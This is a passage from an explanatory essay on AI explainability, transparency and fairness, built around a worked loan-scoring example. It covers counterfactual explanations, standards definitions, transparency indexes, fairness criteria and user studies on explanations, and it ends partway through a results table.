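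Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which measures how much that input typically varies, and adding up the results. Say this deviation is 20 thousand for income, 0.1 for the debt ratio and 2.5 for years in the job. The applicant needs one more point, which they could get in any of these ways:

| Change | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
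| Income rises by 25 thousand | 25 ÷ 20 | 1.25 |
| Debt ratio falls by 0.167 | 0.167 ÷ 0.1 | 1.67 |
| Years in job rise by 5 | 5 ÷ 2.5 | 2.00 |

The closest counterfactual is the higher income. If incomes varied half as much, its distance would double to 2.5, and the software would recommend reducing debts instead, even though the formula and the applicant would be the same.

In ISO/IEC's terms, these counterfactuals express rationales, because they name inputs that did affect the refusal. So Wachter and colleagues deny only that an explanation has to describe the model's inner workings, not that it has to be true. A true counterfactual could even satisfy NIST's final wording, which allows an explanation to give either the reason for an output or the process behind it.

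Rudin objects that the best counterfactual is the one easiest for the applicant to achieve, and the lender doesn't know which one that is. The applicant may not know either until they have asked for a raise and been refused. This is a good argument for publishing the formula, because applicants could then work out their own options and revise them as their circumstances changed. Offering several counterfactuals would only partly solve the problem. A counterfactual about income also wouldn't tell the loan officer that the formula ignores guarantors.

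Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient when people need to understand how a system functions or the rationale for its decision. They also warn that changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice can make a network give it a completely different label. Such a change fits the definition of a counterfactual, but a person would learn almost nothing from it.

Lenders also update their models, so an applicant might reach an income of 75 after the threshold has changed. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could contractually agree to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period, which would make the explanation a promise as well as a description.

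### Useful partial accounts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes between how a model works and what else it can tell us. Post hoc explanations answer the second question. According to Phillips and colleagues, Lipton accepts that these explanations often don't show precisely how a model works, but thinks they can still be useful. For instance, software might support its identification of a cardinal by showing similar cardinals from its training data. A lender could tell an applicant that 9 of the 20 most similar past borrowers defaulted, which would be informative even if the lender's formula never compared the applicant with anyone.

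Phillips and colleagues also report that Gilpin and colleagues would accept a somewhat less complete explanation if it is easier to understand and doesn't obscure the system's key limitations. The example of the 20 borrowers would fail this test if the letter implied that the lender decided by looking them up.

Approximations like LIME's are similarly limited. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) note that a local approximation is accurate only for a particular "slice" of a model. Wachter and colleagues compare using one to pointing a driver north. This is fine for a short trip north, but on a longer one the road may double back, and on a very long one the driver might do better to ignore the compass and find a motorway.

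They also drew straight-line approximations to a curve, all centred on the same point. Some sloped up and others down, depending on how wide a stretch of the curve each had to fit. An applicant could therefore be told that a larger deposit would help or harm their application, and both could be fair summaries of the same model over different ranges. Stating the range, such as "for deposits between 5 and 10 thousand", would make the approximation much less misleading.

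### Do people meet this standard?

Lenders employed loan officers before they had scoring models, and nobody could directly observe how a loan officer reached a decision. Phillips and colleagues reviewed how well people satisfy the four principles and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable.

In research on "choice blindness", people misremember what they chose and then give reasons for a choice they never made. People also invent reasons for their personal opinions and wrongly report which facial features they use to recognise someone. The "introspection illusion" is the mistaken belief that looking inward reveals one's real reasons. Phillips and colleagues also cite evidence that people often decide first and find reasons afterward, and that neural markers of a decision can appear up to 10 seconds before the person is aware of deciding.

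An early brain signal suggests that a decision began before the person noticed, but the reasons they give later could still be correct. Choice blindness is harder to dismiss, because people explain a choice they didn't make, so their reasons can't be the true ones. Still, it shows only that people can invent reasons without realising it, and they may be right about many of their real choices.

Asking people for reasons can also make their decisions worse. Experts do much of their work automatically, and putting it into words can interfere with it. People are usually poor at detecting lies when asked directly whether someone is lying, but can do better on tasks that measure their judgment indirectly. This resembles the supposed trade-off in AI between accuracy and explainability.

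Phillips and colleagues cite research by Jackson and colleagues, who found that most types of explanation forensic scientists give juries are misleading or easy to confuse. This is mainly a failure of meaningfulness, since a forensic scientist can describe their reasoning honestly and still leave jurors with the wrong idea.

If people often fail to give their real reasons, it may seem unfair to demand them from machines. A customer who accepts a loan officer's after-the-fact justification has no obvious grounds for rejecting a similar one from a neural network. Phillips and colleagues report that some people want to hold machines to a much higher standard than humans, while others think it is enough for machines to be as good as humans.

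One reply is that people put up with unreliable explanations from each other because they can't get better ones. Demanding the real reasons is more reasonable when someone can find them. A lender can rerun its model with a different income and see what changes, but it can't make a loan officer forget an applicant and decide again.

A faulty explanation method can also do more damage than a loan officer who misunderstands their own reasons, because it can mislead everyone who applies, not just one officer's customers. The stakes are even higher when a government makes the decision. Adams, commenting on NIST's draft for the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that automated systems used by governments should meet the highest standards of explainability, whatever the law requires.

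The double-standard argument is more persuasive when applied to courts. Judges publish reasons for their rulings, and an appeal court can assess whether those reasons support the ruling without knowing what the judge was thinking. The published reasons can justify the ruling even if the judge's real motive was different.

But a court's reasons give people a way to contest a ruling because the ruling depends on them. If the reasons fail on appeal, the ruling can fall too. Suppose the applicant proves that the three missed payments were the bank's mistake. If the lender then reconsiders the loan, the justification has given the applicant a real way to contest the decision. If the lender just corrects the record and runs the formula again, the score is still 0.0, because the missed payments never affected it.

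## How does explainability differ from transparency?

ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines transparency as the property that appropriate information about a system reaches the relevant people, and explainability as the property that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. Whether applicants are told that the formula uses only income, debt ratio and years in the job is a matter of transparency. An applicant who knew this would not waste time disputing missed payments.

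A lender meets the definition of transparency once the right information has reached its audience, but it meets the definition of explainability only if the audience understands. The two also differ in content. ISO/IEC's examples of appropriate information for transparency include performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and labelling protocols. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include reasons for a particular decision.

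ISO/IEC call both explainability and transparency properties of a system, which is slightly misleading for transparency. A lender can make its formula more transparent by publishing it on a website, without changing the formula itself. Explainability depends much more on the model. If the lender switches to a large neural network, its decisions become harder to explain, however much it publishes.

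### What, how and why

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, distinguishes three terms by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. For the refused applicant, the answers might be these.

| Question | Answer |
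|---|---|
| What happened? | The formula scored the application 0.0, the cut-off was 1, and the lender refused the loan |
| How? | 0.04 × 50 − 6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.0 |
| Why? | Income, debts and time in the job were all worse than average, so the lender expects trouble with repayments |

NIST's account of transparency covers the structure of the model as well as its training data and who decided to deploy it, so transparency can overlap with explainability. When a loan scorer is a readable formula, a lender that discloses the formula has also told people how it reached the decision. The distinction between transparency as "what" and explainability as "how" therefore holds only when the model is unreadable. For example, a lender could publish every weight of a neural network and still leave people unable to tell how it reached a decision.

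"How" and "why" also overlap. "Your debts took 0.6 points more off your score than the average applicant's" describes how the score came about and also gives a reason for the refusal. Even NIST puts descriptions of why a system made a particular prediction under interpretability, but refers readers there to *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, its main publication on explainability.

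An applicant might also ask why an extra tenth on the debt ratio lowers the score by 0.6 points. Neither the sum nor the attributions show the reason. Past borrowers with high debts may have defaulted more often, or a manager may have picked the number. The reason is in the lender's records of its design decisions, which NIST counts as transparency, so answering a "why" question can require transparency.

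An older draft, NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), draws the distinction more usefully, by what a person lacks. Transparency makes up for missing information, explainability for missing technical knowledge, and interpretability for not knowing what a result means. One applicant may not know which inputs the lender uses. Another may have the formula but not know how to work with a weighted sum. A third may correctly calculate a score of 0.0 and still not know whether other lenders would refuse them too. Sending all three the formula would help only the first. The draft is somewhat untidy, though, because it lists transparency both as a way people perceive systems and as a guiding principle.

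### Published but unexplained, secret but explained

People use "black box" for two problems that ISO/IEC separate. A box is closed if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and opaque if its decision process isn't in a form that people can understand.

| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | The loan formula on the lender's website | A language model with downloadable weights |
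| **Secret** | The loan formula in the lender's safe | The lender's private neural network |

COMPAS, which is secret but probably readable, belongs with the formula in the safe.

IBM released the weights of its language model Granite 3.3 and the code to train and run it, and disclosed its data sources and the computing power used. Someone with all of this could still be unable to say why Granite gave one answer and not another, but they would have more ways to investigate, such as saliency maps, which require access to the weights.

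Conversely, a lender could keep its formula secret but tell a refused applicant, "With an income of 75, you would have been approved." The applicant would have a true and understandable explanation but know almost nothing else about the system.

Explanations do leak information, however. Suppose the lender offers three counterfactuals: an income of 75, a debt ratio of 0.233, or 7 years in the job. If the applicant guesses that the lender uses a weighted sum of those three inputs, they can work out the whole rule. Each change closes the same gap, so the lender must approve anyone for whom

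(income − 50) / 25 + (0.4 − debt ratio) / 0.167 + (years − 2) / 5 ≥ 1

For the average applicant, the left side is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the lender approves. Geometrically, three points fix a plane, and this plane separates the approvals from the refusals. A lender with a simple model therefore can't give detailed explanations without revealing its rule. A neural network's boundary can be far more complicated, and three counterfactuals would reveal little of it.

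### The documents that transparency produces

Work on transparency mostly produces documents. A model card, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, is a short report on a trained model's intended use and performance, including its performance for different groups of people. A datasheet, proposed by Gebru and colleagues in 2018, describes a dataset's purpose, collection process, and contents.

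The lender would state in the loan scorer's model card that it designed the formula for people in work and that the formula ignores guarantors. If it set the weights using past loans, it would describe those loans in a datasheet. It should also admit that it can't tell how many of the people it refused would have repaid, because it has no repayment records for them. Neither document would explain any individual refusal, but the retired applicant would learn more from the model card's line about people in work than from a counterfactual about getting a job.

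ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) gives organisations a common vocabulary for such disclosures. ISO/IEC published it in November 2025, and iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) records its adoption as a European standard that same month. The taxonomy has four levels, which would apply to the loan scorer roughly as follows.

| Level | Some of the headings | For the loan scorer |
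|---|---|---|
| Context | Consumer needs, labour practices, environment | Who applies, and what a refusal means for them |
| System | Intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses | For people in work, not for retired people |
| Model | Features, algorithm, procedure for building the model | Three inputs in a weighted sum |
| Dataset | Provenance, biases and limitations | Past loans, without the people whom the lender refused |

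ISO/IEC want this information to help customers decide whether a system suits their situation and help auditors check whether it meets requirements. The headings cover the system and its surroundings, not the reasons for a particular decision.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, treats explainability as part of transparency. It covers autonomous systems such as robots and driverless cars, and grades their transparency from 0 to 5 for several audiences, including users and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require written information and training, and the higher levels require a system that can answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?"

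### Measuring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, from December 2025. That edition's 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power (34 indicators), the model and its release (30), and its use and effects (36).

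Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

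The final average was about 41 out of 100. Some of the scores were:

| Company | Score | Published weights? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No |
| Google | 41 | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes |
| Midjourney | 14 | No |
| xAI | 14 | No |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that companies that publish their model weights score higher on average but aren't necessarily transparent. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but provide little information about them, while Writer keeps its weights private and discloses far more. Wan and colleagues also found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information such as model size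 and architecture.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the sharp drop may partly reflect a harder test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The evidence of a decline is firmer where a company stopped disclosing something specific. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The latest scores also describe models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

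None of the indicators measures whether anyone can explain why a model gave a particular answer. The closest one covers whether users can see a model's intermediate tokens, such as its chain of thought. A company gets the point for showing these tokens even if they misrepresent how the model arrived at the answer. IBM's score of 95 is therefore evidence that IBM discloses a great deal about Granite, but not that Granite is easy to explain.

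A more recent review focuses on what happens after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of Partnership on AI examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 providers document matters such as usage, effects on society, and incidents. Such documentation is also a form of disclosure, and a provider could do it well without explaining any of its models' outputs.

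### Conflicting uses of the word

Lipton calls a model transparent if a person can simulate it, meaning that they can work through its calculations from inputs to output. On this definition, the loan formula is transparent even while it sits in the lender's safe, because anyone who got hold of it could calculate the result. Granite isn't transparent, however much IBM publishes about it. Under ISO/IEC's definition, Granite is transparent and the loan formula isn't.

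Policy texts often combine transparency and explainability, as the ICO's transparency principle does. The OECD has a single AI principle called "Transparency and explainability", which NIST summarised in 2021 as transparency and responsible disclosure "so people can understand and challenge AI-based outcomes". The duty here is to disclose information so that people can understand the outcomes, but a company could disclose it without achieving that goal.

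ISO/IEC complain of "terminological inconsistency" in the field and use "explainability" as an umbrella term, partly to help organisations comply with rules that use different labels. A lender told to be "transparent" should find out whether that means publishing its formula, documenting it, or giving applicants reasons, because if it guesses wrong, it could do a lot of work and still break the rule.

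### Is seeing understanding?

Ananny and Crawford criticise the ideal of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that its advocates tend to assume that seeing inside a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to holding someone accountable. Either step can fail. Publishing a neural network's weights rarely enables people to understand it. A loan applicant who understands a lender's formula and finds it unreasonable may have no power to make the lender change it.

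More disclosure can make understanding harder. NIST warns of information overload, which a lender could exploit by sending applicants 300 pages with the formula only in an appendix. Although the lender would be disclosing everything, one sentence would have served most applicants better.

But some apparent failures of transparency come from disclosing too little. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model with an impressive result had already seen the answers. They need more information to judge the result, and an easier explanation of it wouldn't help.

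The main reply to Ananny and Crawford is that disclosure is necessary, though not sufficient. NIST calls transparency a "needed precursor" to interpretability, because people can't make sense of a system without information about it. For example, a list of the formula's three inputs would show that the letter about a short credit history was false.

How much must be disclosed to check an explanation depends on the explanation. Someone told that an income of 75 would have been enough can't confirm it from the list of inputs, but could do so with an online calculator that doesn't reveal the weights. Checking a claim about what happens inside a neural network usually requires access to the network.

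An auditor, instead of the applicant, could examine the formula and confirm that the lender's letters are true, while the formula stays secret from everyone else. This protects the lender's business, but the applicant then has to trust the auditor as well as the lender.

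## How does explainability differ from fairness?

An auditor could confirm that every letter the lender sends is true and still not know whether the lender is fair. An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, which the auditor can check with one application and the formula. Checking fairness requires comparing people, because fairness concerns how outcomes or treatment are distributed among them. NIST lists explainability and fairness as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI and warns that even a transparent system isn't necessarily fair.

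*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of fairness. Distributive fairness concerns outcomes, procedural fairness concerns the process that produced them, and informational fairness concerns what people are told. Explanations bear most directly on procedural and informational fairness, but the best-established mathematical criteria for fairness concern outcomes.

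### Three criteria that conflict

Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B. Both have an average income of 60 thousand and an average debt ratio of 0.3, but members of A have been in their jobs for an average of 7 years and members of B for 3, so the average score is 2.0 in A and 1.2 in B. If scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2, about 80% of group A reach the cut-off of 1, compared with about 57% of group B.

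To say whether this is fair, the lender needs a criterion. Let G be the applicant's group, S the score, D = 1 an approval, and Y = 1 an applicant who would repay. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Equalised odds requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

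Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups, so that applicants with equal scores are equally likely to repay:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every s

(If the score is itself a probability of repayment, both sides should also equal s.)

The simplest way to compare the criteria is to treat the decision as a score with two values, approve and refuse. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of approved applicants and 70% of refused applicants would repay. Of 1,000 applicants in group A, 720 of the 800 approved and 140 of the 200 refused would repay, so the lender approves 720 of the group's 860 good payers, or 84%. In group B, where the lender approves 570 of 1,000 applicants, it approves 513 of 814 good payers, or 63%.

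| Criterion | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share approved | 80% | 57% |
| Equalised odds | Share of good payers approved | 84% | 63% |
| Equalised odds | Share of defaulters approved | 57% | 31% |
| Calibration | Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration | Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 70% | 70% |

The lender's decisions are calibrated but violate the other two criteria. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.71, so the decisions would also fail a rule of thumb from US anti-discrimination law that the ratio should be at least 0.8. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) use this test in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

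Goyal and colleagues note that a model can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Equalised odds and calibration conflict whenever the groups have different base rates, meaning here the share of each group that would repay (86% and 81%). The reason is a rule of probability:

odds of repaying among approved applicants = odds of repaying in the whole group × (share of good payers approved ÷ share of defaulters approved)

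Under equalised odds, the term in brackets is the same for both groups. If the groups start with different odds of repaying, their approved applicants must also have different odds, which violates calibration. The same argument applies to refused applicants, and to scores with many values if the whole score has to satisfy both criteria. Both criteria can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if the lender approves every good payer and refuses every defaulter.

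So the lender has to choose between calibration, which keeps a score equally informative about both groups, and equalised odds, which protects good payers in group B from being refused more often than good payers in group A. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that when base rates differ, a decision-maker could reach demographic parity by selecting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. The lender can check demographic parity by counting approvals, but it can't fully check equalised odds because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

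### Explained but unequal, equal but unexplained

An applicant from group B has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 3 years in the job. The applicant's score is 0.8, and the lender writes, "With four years in your job, you would have been approved." The letter is true and easy to understand, and an applicant from group A with the same numbers would get the same one. The lender could send accurate letters like this to all 200 refused applicants in group A and all 430 in group B without changing the disparity, and no single letter would reveal it.

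Whether the disparity is unfair depends partly on why members of group B have spent less time in their jobs. They may like to change employers, or employers may dismiss them first when business is bad. Deck and colleagues cite the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that ignoring group membership is fair only if differences between groups come from personal choices and not from structural injustice. The loan formula contains no information about the cause of these differences.

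Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a lottery that approves 68% of each group, about as many loans as before. The lottery satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, because applicants in both groups have the same 68% chance of approval whether or not they would repay. It isn't calibrated, since 86% of the approved applicants in group A would repay and only 81% in group B. NIST's first principle allows the lender to explain the process by describing the draw. But the lender has no reason beyond chance for refusing one applicant and approving another, and nothing a refused applicant could have changed on the form would have made a difference.

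The two systems also differ in individual fairness, which requires treating similar people alike. The formula always gives identical applicants the same decision, whereas the lottery gives them the same chance but often different results.

A system can also be unfair in ways that none of these criteria detect. NIST notes that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. If a blind person can't complete the lender's online form, they never become an applicant, so they don't appear in any of the percentages.

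### Can an explanation reveal bias?

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would expose unfair models. Deck and colleagues collected such claims from 175 articles and sorted them into seven types. One type was that explainable AI helps achieve fairness, without specifying which kind. Three others were that it lets people report unfairness, find its sources, or reduce it. The last three were that explanations inform people's judgments of fairness, make systems seem fairer, and let people apply their own ideas of what is fair. Deck and colleagues found that many of the claims were vague, lacked a moral argument, or went beyond what the methods can do.

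Auditors often test for bias by using LIME or SHAP to check whether a model relies on a sensitive feature, such as gender or race, and consider the model fair if it doesn't. The loan formula would pass this test because group membership isn't an input, so its attribution is zero for every applicant. But the formula still approves far fewer members of group B, because years in the job is a proxy, an input that correlates with group membership and can stand in for it.

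The test can also fail a model that approves both groups equally. If the lender lowered the cut-off for group B from 1 to 0.2, which the law might not allow, it would approve about 80% of both groups. Group membership would then decide many applications, so the auditor would object to this version even though it satisfies demographic parity, having cleared the original, which doesn't. As Deck and colleagues put it, low importance of a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity between groups.

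Using a sensitive feature can even correct a distortion. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from standardised tests. Some students can afford training and can retake the test, so the same score may predict different things for different groups. A model can allow for this if group membership is one of its inputs. Otherwise, it has to treat the same score the same way for every student.

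An auditor can test fairness of outcomes directly by comparing outcomes across groups. If the auditor knows each applicant's group and the lender's decisions, they can find the gap between 80% and 57% without seeing the formula or any explanations. Explanations are more relevant to procedural fairness. Someone who thinks a lender should never consider race, whatever the effect on approval rates, needs to know what information the model uses.

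### What people notice

An explanation might still help people overrule a biased model. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decide whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. The six wrong recommendations all followed gender stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers or men teachers as professors. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw highlighted words that were either relevant to the job, such as "research", or associated with gender, such as pronouns. The highlighting came from two different models, but everyone got the same recommendations.

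Participants rated the model that used job-related words 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the model that used gendered words 2.54, although both gave identical advice. According to Gallaga's summary of the research, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, those who saw gendered words were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI than those who saw job-related words. But they were no better at identifying wrong recommendations. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant.

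Explanations that highlighted gendered words reduced one disparity. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of women professors for teachers but only 22% of men professors, a gap of 19 points. With the gendered explanations, the gap fell to 10 points, partly because participants mistook more of the men for teachers. This made decisions fairer by the standard of equalised odds, but it did so by redistributing the mistakes. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

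Goyal and colleagues studied a case closer to the loan formula. They analysed the responses of 350 people who predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Participants had help from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased against women. Among the applicants whom participants saw, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. It used gender directly for some participants and the applicant's university for others. University worked as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

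The charts made people more likely to recognise the bias when gender was one of the bars, but had no significant effect on perceptions of fairness when the bar was labelled with a university. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who didn't, so their decisions were less equal even when they had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

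Telling people what the charts left out helped. Participants in the university version learned that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. After that, those with explanations recognised the unfairness more often and accepted more women. Those without explanations also recognised the unfairness, but their decisions didn't become significantly more equal. The explanations seem to have been useful once people knew what to look for.

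The design of an explanation also affects whether people notice a model's bias. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 non-experts various charts explaining biased and unbiased loan models. The charts that people understood best also made them perceive more bias and trust the models less. Stating each input's contribution explicitly improved bias detection by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. A chart could also increase trust by making bias less noticeable, without any change to the model.

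More information about a model isn't always better, even when it is accurate. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested a model that predicted that every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The 83 participants received different amounts of true information about the model. Those who received the most agreed with it 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Only three participants partly identified what drove the predictions, and none identified it fully.

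The participants in that study didn't have the one fact they needed, so a relevant explanation might have worked. The study does show that people may mistake a large amount of information for a good explanation. Deck and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers produced explanations that made unfair models look fair.

Daish and colleagues took a more direct approach by showing people a chart of the AI's bias. Forty-eight participants decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying orders: alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and bias charts. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. A participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates differed by an average of 27 percentage points when deciding alone, 19 with recommendations, and 14 with both recommendations and charts.

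This evidence is weaker than it seems, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. Tossing a coin for every candidate would produce average gaps of 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly what the experiment found. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the coin-tossing figures suggest otherwise. A convincing test would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

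### When some groups get worse explanations

Explanations can match a model's answers less often for some groups of people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. They measured fidelity as the share of cases in which an explanation's simple model gives the same answer as the original model, and compared it across sexes or races.

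The largest gap came from LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted bar exam results. For the worst-served racial group, fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below the average. A developer who checked only the average would have greatly overestimated fidelity for that group. But the corresponding gaps on the intensive care and reoffending data were below 1 point. The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest.

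SHAP showed no gaps between groups when it used every input, because its attributions add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer inputs, as developers often do to keep explanations short. Shortening explanations can therefore make them less faithful to the model for some groups than for others.

Unequal fidelity can also hide or exaggerate bias in the original model. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

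parity gap of the explanation − parity gap of the model = average error for group A − average error for group B

where an error is the explanation's prediction minus the model's. Suppose a simple imitation of the loan scorer approves 75% of group A and 65% of group B. It is 5 points too low for A and 8 points too high for B, so it shows a gap of 10 points when the real one is 23. Someone who judged the lender by the imitation would calculate a ratio of 0.87 and see little wrong.

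Retraining the explanations with more weight on difficult cases reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets, but did not eliminate them. Making the original model fairer also reduced the gaps in most cases. For the bar exam, however, the fairer model predicted that over 99% of students would pass, and when nearly everyone gets the same prediction, it is easy to treat groups equally and to explain the results equally well.

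Balagopalan and colleagues mention that concurrent work by Dai and colleagues, using different measures, also found that explanation quality can vary between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, argues that the fairness of explanations should be its own field, because neither fair outcomes nor explanations that are good on average guarantee it. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the same issue in language models, which may justify the same decision differently to different people.

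Even when explanations are accurate, one group may have to improve more than another to be approved. Refused applicants in group A fall short of the cut-off by 0.67 points on average, and those in group B by 0.89. If the lender sends each of them a true counterfactual stating how much more income they would have needed, the amount will average about 17 thousand for group A and about 22 thousand for group B. Deck and colleagues describe this as a question of the fairness of recourse, which approval rates don't measure.

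### Locating the proxy

Explanations are most useful after someone has found a disparity and wants to know its cause. The lender's approval figures show that group B does worse, but finding out why requires both the formula's weights and the groups' average inputs. The groups have the same average income and debt ratio, so those inputs contribute nothing to the difference in average scores. Years in the job contribute 0.2 × (3 − 7) = −0.8, which is the whole difference between the average scores of 1.2 and 2.0.

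For a model that nobody can read, Daish and colleagues describe a method that works from outside. Software shuffles one input at random among all the applicants, runs the model again and measures how much the disparity changes. It repeats this several times and averages the results:

contribution of input j = original disparity − average disparity after shuffling j

If the lender shuffled incomes, the gap in approval rates would stay at about 23 points, so income contributes nothing to it. If the lender shuffled years in the job, both groups would average 5 years and a score of 1.6, and the gap would disappear. Years in the job therefore accounts for the full 23 points.

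The lender would then know which input to investigate. It could check whether years in the job help to predict repayment. If they don't, it could drop that input, adjust the cut-off and close the gap without approving more defaulters. If they do, it would have to decide whether better predictions justify refusing so many more people in group B. It could also look for a replacement, such as years in the same occupation, which would count the twenty years someone had spent doing the same work for a rival firm.

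## How can we measure whether people understand an explanation?

ITI asked NIST how anyone would measure whether an explanation is meaningful, and there are several answers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests into three levels.

At the most demanding level, real users do a real task. The lender could send half its refused applicants the attribution table and the other half a counterfactual, then count how many in each group qualify within a year. At the second level, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the formula's decisions about invented applicants, which is cheaper and faster. At the third level, researchers test no people and measure something they expect to go with understanding, such as the number of inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this makes most sense once experiments with people have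 shown that the measure works.

### Predicting what the model will do

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs. In a forward simulation test, the person sees an input and predicts the output. A question about the loan scorer might be: "An applicant has an income of 70 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.5 and 4 years in the job. Will the lender approve the loan?" The answer is no, because the score is 2.8 − 3.0 + 0.8 = 0.6. Someone with the formula can calculate this, but someone who has only read a few refusal letters would need to have learned that heavy debts can outweigh a good income.

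In a counterfactual simulation test, a person sees one decision with its explanation and predicts what would happen if the input changed. For example, they might be told that a lender refused an applicant with an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 2 years in the job, then asked what the lender would have decided if the income had been 65 thousand and the debt ratio 0.3. The new score is 2.6 − 1.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the lender would have approved. A person with the attribution table and the cut-off could work this out, but a person told only that an income of 75 thousand would have been enough could not, because that explanation does not show how the debt ratio affects the decision.

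Simulation tests are easy to design badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it next to the test item can read off the answer. They therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. They also measured how well people did before seeing any explanations, and chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, participants who were good at the task could predict an accurate model's outputs without knowing how it worked.

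The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Together they made 2,166 predictions about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, their predictions were correct about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations.

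| Method | What the explanation contains | Reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
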